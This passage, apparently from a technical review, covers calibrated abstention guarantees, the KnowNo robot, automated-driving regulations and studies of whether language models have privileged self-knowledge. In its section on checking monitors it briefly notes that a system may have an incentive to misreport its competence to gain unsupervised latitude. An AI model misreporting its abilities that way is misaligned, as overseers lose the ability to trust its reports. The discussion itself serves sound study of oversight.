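| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% |
| ImageNet, best guess | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet, top five | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

The CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it had to classify them all. The guarantee held in every reported test, including those with looser targets.

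The confidence signal was the highest probability that the network gave to any category. It doesn't have to be calibrated, because the algorithm uses it only to rank cases. With a poor signal, the system must reject more cases to reach the same error rate. When 60% of ImageNet pictures were accepted, the network's best guess was wrong 10% of the time with this signal and more than 20% of the time with an alternative signal, which measured how much the output varied when random parts of the network were switched off.

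### The same idea for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies this approach to questions a model can answer or decline. Its method, CIC, scores each answer in a calibration set by semantic entropy, using ten samples per question, and marks the answer right or wrong. CIC then computes an upper bound for each threshold and keeps the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

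They tried two formulas for the bound. One is the exact calculation above. The other, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is simpler:

$$b = \frac{e}{m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The simpler Hoeffding bound is much looser when errors are rare. After 299 answers without an error, the exact bound is 1% and the Hoeffding bound is 7.1%. The Hoeffding bound would reach 1% only after almost 15,000 answers without an error. On trivia questions, with a target error rate of 5%, the Hoeffding version found no threshold for six of the seven models tested. The exact version always found one for four of them.

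Dong and Shinnou split each set of questions at random into calibration and test halves and repeated this 100 times. The table shows results for three of the models on commonsense questions, using the exact bound. The averages include only the splits where the method found a threshold.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate when answering everything | 16.8% | 27.1% | 34.7% |
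| Target 5%: splits with no threshold | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Target 5%: questions answered | 66.1% | 39.1% | 4.1% |
| Target 5%: error rate | 4.4% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Target 10%: questions answered | 86.5% | 60.8% | 13.2% |
| Target 10%: error rate | 9.2% | 9.0% | 7.1% |

Vicuna-13B's 5.5% error rate is above the target, which can happen without contradicting the theorem. The theorem limits how often the method produces a bad threshold across all splits, including those where it produces none. With $\delta$ at 5%, up to 5 splits in 100 may produce a bad threshold, and 5 would be a large share of the 14 that produced any threshold. When a model is weak, the splits that produce a threshold tend to be those whose calibration half happened to contain few confident mistakes. A developer who keeps collecting new calibration sets until one passes would therefore lose the guarantee.

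The theorem also doesn't quite describe the method that produced these numbers. The proof requires a list of thresholds chosen in advance and divides $\delta$ by their number. The experiments instead check every score in the data without dividing $\delta$. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which examines thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure, but their printed procedure continues after failures. The error rates in the tests were mostly below target, so the gap may matter little in practice. Following the proof would not require many more answers either. With 100 thresholds, a 5% bound would need 149 answers without an error instead of 59.

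### A robot that asks when two actions remain

An instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous when there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask which bowl the person means.

In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next actions for a robot, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns a probability to each option, and KnowNo keeps those whose probability passes a threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a person to choose among them, and the person stops the robot if the right action isn't there.

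The threshold comes from scenarios in which people have marked the right action. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the right action these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

KnowNo subtracts each from 1 to get a score for how badly the model did, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. If the permitted failure rate is $\epsilon$ and there are $N$ scenarios, the cut-off $\hat{q}$ is the score in position

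$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

when they are sorted from lowest to highest. With $\epsilon = 20\%$, this is the eighth of the nine scores, or 0.70. The robot therefore keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both stay and the robot asks. If it gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl, only that action stays and the robot acts.

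If the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all the scores are ranked. In eight of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the right action has an 80% chance of staying in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine scenarios that the team might have collected. About one set in twenty would give a threshold that keeps the right action in fewer than 57% of new scenarios. Ren and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the particular set they collected, so they used 400 scenarios and a stricter cut-off. For a failure rate of at most 15% with 99% confidence, their formula sets the calibration limit at about 11%.

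### Tasks with several steps

Guarantees for single steps can produce only a weak guarantee for the whole task. If a robot has a 95% chance of keeping the right action at each of five steps, and the errors are independent, it keeps the right action at all five only 77% of the time. If the same confusion causes every error, the figure is closer to 95%. The designer usually doesn't know which case applies.

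KnowNo treats a whole task as one calibration case. It scores the task by the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step. If that step passes the threshold, all the others do too, so the guarantee covers the complete sequence regardless of how errors at different steps are related.

In any test, related cases should not be counted as independent. For example, one patch of glare can affect all 300 frames that a camera records during a drive. A tester who counts those frames as 300 independent cases will claim far more confidence than the evidence supports.

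### What KnowNo achieved

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on single instructions for a simulated arm that rearranges blocks and bowls. Some instructions left out a number ("a few blocks"), a location or the usual name of an object. Across 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity, KnowNo came closer overall to the 85% target than the alternatives did.

Simple Set, the main method used for comparison, adds actions from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a chosen level. On real robots, the team adjusted that level so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often, then compared how much help each needed. One robot sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, in 50 trials for each method. The other handled objects in an office kitchen.

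| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Much of the success came from human help, which the sorting robot needed in 92% of trials. The method guarantees that the robot and its helper together choose the right plan often enough, so a robot that asked about everything would also satisfy it. A weak language model makes the robot ask more often. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of their content, plans still met the target, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time.

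In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, well below the target. The guarantee assumes that the robot has perceived the objects correctly, that it can carry out the action it selects, and that the person answers correctly. If people chose the wrong action in 5% of the sorting trials in which the robot asked for help, that alone could add almost 5 percentage points to the failure rate.

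### Where the guarantees stop

A guarantee about average performance can hold even when the system does badly on one group of cases, as with the pedestrian detector that averaged 90% but did poorly at night. If one instruction in ten is ambiguous, a robot could keep the right action in 98% of the clear cases and only 18% of the ambiguous ones and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating separately for each group would prevent this, but it requires much more data. A 1% bound for each of ten combinations of weather and lighting requires 2,990 accepted cases without an error, and collecting enough cases of the rarest combination may take years.

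The mix of cases can also change after calibration. A delivery robot might be wrong in 1% of the daytime cases it accepts and 15% of the night-time ones. If one accepted case in ten comes at night, its error rate is 2.4%, within a 5% target. In winter, when half of the accepted cases come at night, the rate rises to 8%, although neither the robot nor its threshold has changed. This distribution shift breaks the assumption behind all of these methods, which is that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Terven and colleagues' learned filter, calibrated on trivia, did well there but lost points on a different set of factual questions.

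Ren and colleagues suggest collecting calibration data in the home where the robot will work. This avoids the mismatch between the laboratory and the home, but doesn't account for later changes in the home. An operator can also record outcomes during use and recalibrate when errors become more common, but only after some errors have happened.

An update to the model can have the same effect. Dong and Shinnou's proof assumes that the model and the way it generates answers stay fixed. Suppose an update to the model in the earlier example leaves all its answers unchanged but makes it more consistent, so its entropy falls. The old threshold might then accept 700 answers instead of 300, and the observed error rate would rise from 1% to 5%. Yang and colleagues found that training a model to assess itself can also change its ability to solve problems. Collecting a new calibration set is practical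 for KnowNo, where labelling took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones, but a car maker would need far more time.

This kind of test is impractical for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens at most once in a million cases, a tester needs about three million cases without a failure. At one minute each, these would take almost six years of continuous testing. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million cases. The bound also counts all failures equally, whether the robot drops a spoon or a kettle of boiling water, so a low overall error rate is only weak evidence that the worst outcomes are rare.

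### Checking the checker

A failure predictor can be wrong, so a cautious engineer may want a second system to check it, and then a third to check the second. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich's second-level assessor, for example, estimates whether a robot's first assessment is right. That assessor can also be wrong, and there is no obvious level at which to stop adding checks.

Extra levels of monitoring are useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of a robot's failures and a second catches 90% of those the first one misses, so together they catch 99%. If both use the same camera and fog obscures its view, the second monitor may catch none of the failures the first one misses, and testing it in clear weather would not reveal this.

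A tester can end the regress of monitors checking monitors by measuring the outcomes of the whole system. The robot and all its monitors form one system that either puts the bowl in the microwave safely or doesn't. The tester can count those outcomes without knowing how many monitors there are or how they work, and 299 accepted cases without an error support the same 1% bound on the error rate whether the system has five monitors or none. Outcomes should also be counted independently because a system may have an incentive to misreport its competence, for instance if its reports determine how much it may do unsupervised.

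A guarantee also depends on measuring errors correctly. For trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated it similar enough to the reference answer. Such a program could rate two different answers as very similar if they differ by only one letter, as KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D do. If 5% of accepted answers are labelled wrong, and 3% of those labelled right are also wrong, the real error rate is almost 8%. A guarantee of 5% would then hold only for the labels. Human judges or a better sensor can reduce such errors, and testers can estimate the remainder by checking a sample of labels more carefully. At some point they have to accept a measurement on grounds independent of the system under test, as people do with a thermometer.

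### What driving rules require

Car regulators cannot wait for three million failure-free trials of every kind of hazard. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) instead requires a car to check its own abilities and specifies what the car must do when they fall short. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed for long periods while a person stays available to take over. The system may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. According to the United Nations, the regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes while making an emergency stop on its own.

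The car must continuously check for faults and monitor the distance at which its sensors can recognise objects. For example, after starting, it must detect at least one object at or beyond the manufacturer's declared range. This is outside evidence that the sensor can detect objects that far away that day, but one detection provides little information about how often the sensor misses them.

The system must set its maximum speed according to what its sensors can do in the current environment, and must be able to stop for a stationary obstacle at any speed up to that maximum. Braking at 5 m/s², a car needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. If heavy rain cuts its detection range to 50 metres, it has to slow to about 80 km/h or less. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how often obstacles appear, so it is useful for rare events that testing can't cover.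 It still relies on the car measuring its detection range correctly.

Under another rule, a car that detects nothing behind it in the next lane before an ordinary lane change must still assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond its sensor range. The assumed speed is 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

The system must recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver. Some, such as a motorway exit, are known in advance. For others, such as road works, bad weather or missing lane markings, the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects them. The driver must also be available, and the system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have each confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds.

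If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must intensify the warning within four seconds and then bring itself to a stop. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the first request before it begins stopping. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit for such a stop, adds another 163 metres. Unless it slows down earlier, the car travels more than half a kilometre after the first request. A useful self-assessment therefore has to predict the loss of competence while the car can still drive, for example by detecting fog before it blocks the cameras' view.

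The car must recognise every such situation, with no permitted error rate, and no finite test could establish that it does. The manufacturer has to declare the types of situation in which the car will ask for a handover, and inspectors assess this safety approach alongside track and road tests. The approach has the same weakness as assumption-alignment tracking, because a manufacturer can declare only the situations it has thought of.

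### Rules for cars without a driver

A car with nobody ready to drive has to reach a safe stop by itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers such vehicles on predefined routes, in predefined areas and in car parks. It defines the operational design domain as the conditions the system was designed for, including weather, place and time of day. When the car reaches the boundary of that domain, it may slow down, request help from a remote operator or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that ends in a stable stop. The remote operator may confirm or request certain actions but may not drive. Cars that also have a manual mode may switch modes only at a standstill, so they don't travel half a kilometre while a driver takes over.

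Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This is measurable, at least for common kinds of crash, and the regulation provides for manufacturers to collect and report safety data from vehicles in use.

The first global rules for fully automated driving came in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They do not cover assisted driving (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). One version is a technical regulation that countries put into effect through their own laws. The other, draft Regulation No. 185, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

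The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), written while the technical regulation was still a draft, notes that the draft relies on "safety assurance" instead of explicit performance figures. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and document an argument that the car is safe. They also have to monitor cars after release. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that systems relying on a person as a fallback must check that the person is ready before handing over, and bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a mandatory Chinese standard with a similar requirement will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

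Requiring a documented argument instead of a fixed error rate is understandable, because measuring how often a rare failure occurs would take so many trials. It leaves more to inspectors, who have to judge whether the manufacturer has considered the right hazards. Monitoring after release can eventually supply millions of cases, including some that nobody listed. But a software update can change how a car perceives the road or when it asks for help, and the miles driven before the update are then evidence about a different system.

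## Whether accurate self-assessment shows self-knowledge

A language model can predict whether it will answer correctly, with good calibration and a high AUROC, just by telling easy questions from hard ones. Someone else who knew how often the model gets each kind right could make the same predictions, so good scores don't show that the model knows anything about itself.

Self-knowledge requires at least some privileged knowledge, which an outside observer lacks. For language models, a second model of similar ability that has learned from the first model's record is a fairer outside observer than PaliGemma was for the robot policy.

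### Letting another model make the forecast

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own success and each other's on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 of the target model's results and tested it on about 3,500 new questions. One version received only the question, and the other also received the target's answer. The table gives each predictor's AUROC.

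| What is predicted | Qwen predicts | Llama predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's success, from the question | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's success, from the question | 0.753 | 0.747 |
| Qwen's success, with its answer shown | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's success, with its answer shown | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicts Llama's success better than Llama does in every row. If models had much special knowledge of their own success, Llama should be the better predictor. Qwen's lead is largest when it is given Llama's answer, probably because it can answer more of the questions correctly itself.

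Qwen's general superiority could still mask a small private signal, but averaging over both models removes that effect. From the question alone, self-prediction averages 0.755 and cross-prediction 0.743. With answers shown, cross-prediction is higher, at 0.830 compared with 0.813 for self-prediction. One pair of models is too few to tell whether the first difference is real.

Xiao and colleagues instead emphasise accuracy, such as 77.6% when Llama predicts from the question whether it will answer correctly, and 78.2% when Qwen makes the same prediction about Llama. Those two figures are weak evidence because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate.

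Other comparisons in the same paper support this conclusion. Without any training, Qwen3-8B judged four other models' success better than those models judged their own. Training on other models' results also helped it judge itself. Its AUROC on its own answers was 0.835 after training on only its own results and 0.867 after training on the results of eight models, including itself.

There may have been little private information about each model to find. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) estimates how much of a model's pattern of results is specific to that model. For success rates across subjects, the share was only about 4%, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. When a model saw the exact questions and forecast its own success rates, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.43 with the real rates. When it forecast the rates of capable AI agents in general, the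 correlation was 0.40. The average of other models' real results had a much higher correlation, 0.83.

### Questions on which the models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for private signals in the cases where models differ. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B at the end of each question, before the model answered. They then trained probes on Llama's results to predict whether Llama would be right. One probe used Llama's activity, and others used Qwen's or Gemma's activity on the same question.

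On the full test sets, reading a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. A probe that perfectly predicted Gemma's success from Gemma's activity would therefore also be right about Llama on about 80% of factual questions, despite having no information about Llama. Because another model's activity can predict Llama's success that well, a real private signal in Llama could easily go unnoticed.

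The team therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on those questions, because a retrained probe could predict Llama's results by reversing Gemma's success signal, without any other information about Llama.

On factual questions where the models disagreed, the self-probe beat the best outside probe in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was about 5%, but this figure needs some care. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closed:

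$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

In a follow-up that added a larger model as a competitor, the gains in AUROC itself ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 for the original three models. The largest was for Gemma on trivia, where the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for the self-probe and 0.50 for the best outside probe. Using each network's best layer instead of averaging over layers raised the gains to between 0.03 and 0.08. The signal seems real, but a system that relied on it alone would do little better than chance on these questions.

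Choosing only disagreements also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. The imaginary probe that reads Gemma perfectly is wrong about Llama on all of them, so even a self-probe that guessed at random would beat it. That result would show that Gemma's activity carries private information about Gemma, but it wouldn't show whether Llama's activity does the same for Llama. A probe that reads both models' activity would avoid the problem. If adding Llama's activity to Gemma's improved the forecasts on all questions, Llama's activity would have to contain information that Gemma's lacks.

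The self-probe's advantage appeared at a depth that fits the idea of a private memory. There was no advantage in the early layers, which mostly process the wording of a question. It emerged between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network and then grew, as one would expect if it reflected whether the model had found the fact. Public cues still accounted for most of the performance, since probes that read the model's activity on only the names and nouns in a question kept between 54% and 75% of the above-chance performance on factual datasets.

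In mathematics the self-probe had no advantage, even on disagreements. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that a problem's difficulty is determined by its structure, which is available to any model. The timing of the measurement could also explain the result. The probe read the models' activity before they wrote their answers, which could be at most 32 tokens long for a fact but up to 2,048 for a maths problem. At that point, it may not be settled whether a model will make a mistake in its tenth line of algebra.

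### Declining a test

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals. In an opt-out experiment, an animal gets perception or memory tests of varying difficulty and may skip the ones it is unsure about. If it mostly skips tests it would have failed, it seems to be monitoring its own uncertainty. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes the dispute over this interpretation. Smith and colleagues (2003) and Hampton (2001) supplied behavioural evidence of such monitoring, and Carruthers (2008) offered explanations that did not require it.

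In an imaginary experiment, an animal must report whether a tone is high or low, or skip the trial for a small, certain reward. Tones near the middle often lead to mistakes, so the animal could learn to treat them as a cue to skip, just as it learns to treat high tones as a cue to press one lever. It could do this without assessing itself.

A memory test is harder to explain away, because two trials can look the same while the animal remembers one picture and has forgotten the other. But the animal could still learn to skip the test whenever a long time has passed since the picture appeared. The experimenter would have to compare trials with equal delays, for much the same reason that Ashuach and colleagues compared questions on which models disagreed. According to Singh and colleagues, progress in the animal dispute eventually required evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour.

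Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the opt-out test for language models. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a teammate's record on earlier questions, then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. Ackerman compared the model's choices with its results on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for visible features of the questions such as topic and length.

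Many models tended to keep the questions they could answer, but the relationship was weak. The partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, never exceeded 0.3. It reached almost 0.5 when Ackerman replaced success with the spread of the model's own answer probabilities, so models were responding more to their uncertainty than to whether they were right. Several also misused visible cues, passing on more questions with numeric answers even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 and its teammate did better together than either did alone.

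The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate the specific answer it would give. The model sees an old question again, without its old answer, and is told that the answer was wrong, so it should now give a different one. Many models changed their answers more often after this message than after a neutral one saying the earlier answer had been lost, though at best about half as often as they should have. Ackerman found that choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain the results for three OpenAI models on either question set.

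### Predicting behaviour rather than success

Self-prediction has its clearest advantage on questions about what a model will do, rather than whether its answer will be correct. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict properties of answers they had not yet given, such as the second character of the next word in a sentence. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common property. After training on its own behaviour, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

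Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the result, though it could explain the one for Qwen and Llama on MMLU. More data didn't help GPT-4o much in predicting Llama, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about, which would also explain why the method failed for long outputs such as film reviews. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's doubts.

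*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) suggests that a model may predict its own answers better than another model can without having self-knowledge. Models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so a model may have this advantage just because it makes predictions in much the same way it answers. A near-copy of the model could predict its answers well for the same reason, so a fair test would compare the model's self-predictions with those of a near-copy.

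Later results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family that gave the same answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also finds privileged access in frontier models. Blandfort and Pawar found negligible privileged access across nine tests of behaviour, such as giving in to pressure or breaking a policy. When models saw the exact test items, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with their own behaviour, compared with 0.35 for the averaged self-descriptions of other models. This failure is more informative than the one on capability, because in some of these tests most of the variation was specific to the model.

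### When private access matters

There is a good case that the origin of an estimate is irrelevant for a system that has to act. Chow's rule works equally well whether the probability of success comes from the system's internals, the appearance of the task or another computer. The forest drone's failure predictor was useful without any privileged knowledge. An outside predictor may even be better, because a fault in the system is less likely to damage the predictor too.

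The argument works as long as competence depends on things an observer can see. Suppose a robot picks up cups with 95% success until a pad inside its gripper wears out, which cuts the rate to 40%. The cups look the same, so an observer who goes by them and the robot's record will still forecast 95%. An observer who averages the last 20 attempts will still forecast about 81% after five attempts with the worn pad, three of which will typically have failed. An observer faces the same difficulty with a language model that has lost a fact during an update, because the question about that fact hasn't changed.

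Private access in this sense can have an ordinary explanation. A pressure sensor in the gripper would reveal the worn pad, and an observer connected to the sensor would have the same information as the robot. An engineer with a complete copy of a language model could in principle compute anything that the model can. Whether knowledge is privileged therefore depends on which observer one has in mind. Singh and colleagues mention one way to define the comparison, which comes from Song and colleagues. The test is whether the system's report is more reliable than anything a third party could get with the same amount of computing or less.

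For Singh and colleagues, introspection in a strong sense also requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network passed a threshold could be very reliable without doing this. The distinction matters for a theory of self-knowledge, but a robot with such a rule for its gripper would still stop at the right moments. For deciding when to stop, it is enough that the estimate responds to the system's present condition, and not only to the task's appearance and past results.

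### Changing the ability while the task looks the same

Comparing a system's predictions about itself with another system's predictions about it can't establish self-knowledge, because the other system may always be slightly too weak or too different for a fair comparison. A more direct test is to change the system's ability while keeping everything an outside observer can see the same, then check whether the system's estimate of its ability changes.

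For a language model, researchers could erase a set of facts and ask for confidence in the same questions before and after. Let $p$ be the success rate and $c$ the average confidence, and let $\Delta$ mean the change from before to after. Group A contains questions about the erased facts, and group B contains questions the model can answer as well as before. The sensitivity of the estimate is then

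$$k = \frac{\Delta c_A - \Delta c_B}{\Delta p_A - \Delta p_B}.$$

The value of $k$ is 0 if confidence does not follow the loss of ability and 1 if it follows fully. Suppose success on the erased facts falls from 80% to 30%, and confidence on them falls from 78% to 70%. Suppose also that confidence on the other questions falls from 78% to 73%, while success on them stays at 80%. Then 5 of the 8 points of confidence lost on the erased facts are a general loss of confidence, and $k$ is only 3/50, or 0.06. An outside predictor that uses the questions and the old record always scores 0, because its inputs have not changed.

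The model has to give its estimates before it sees any new results, and the prompt must not mention that facts were removed. A third copy should undergo an equally large but harmless alteration, in case the model responds to being altered rather than to being worse. Restoring the facts should bring the estimate back up. The method of removal also matters, because if researchers replace a true fact with a false one, a model with perfect access to its memory could remain confident. It may be unable to tell the false memory from a true one.

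Several existing experiments contain parts of this test. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal activity of eight models during one of two sentences, without changing the text. At suitable strengths, the models could identify the disturbed sentence at least 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. But they were asked about the disturbance, not whether they would still succeed at a task. For most of the experiments, the researchers chose strengths at which the models still answered simple questions almost perfectly. Using stronger noise and asking the models how confident they are would bring this design very close to the causal test.

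Detecting a disturbance may also be too easy to reveal much. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences in an untrained network, and a linear probe identified which one 37% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Models may also mistake odd inputs for internal changes. Singh and colleagues pushed four models towards a concept through the prompt alone, and the models often reported that someone had tampered with their activity, even when told to distinguish the two. This is why the copy with the harmless alteration is necessary.

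In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence estimate while keeping the questions the same. They did this by adding a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the model's internal activity. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. A confidence signal therefore controls whether this model answers, but the signal wasn't very informative. Assuming the push changed only which questions the model answered, the extra answers it gave when pushed towards high confidence were right about 51% of the time, compared with 59% for the answers it gave at its most cautious.

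In a follow-up, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, which changed its behaviour on other prompts too. None of this training involved predictions. On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so the predictions had followed the change at least in part. However, the training changed the model's choice of words, and the result might be different if the model lost an ability instead.

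The evidence on whether self-assessment follows a loss of ability is less encouraging, though none of it comes from a study designed to test this. When Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues' training damaged a model's science ability, the model didn't adjust its choices about what to delegate. But the training rewarded the model for matching the old labels, so this shows only that a learned self-assessment can stop matching the ability it describes. Cao and colleagues' robot with damaged wheels kept predicting success for some time in an unchanged maze. The hidden disruptions in EmbodiedMonitor changed the simulated home but not the models' abilities.

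The full test would take little work to run on language models. Every update gives a developer two versions of a model, the newer one usually better at some tasks and worse at others, and both can state their confidence before answering the same questions.
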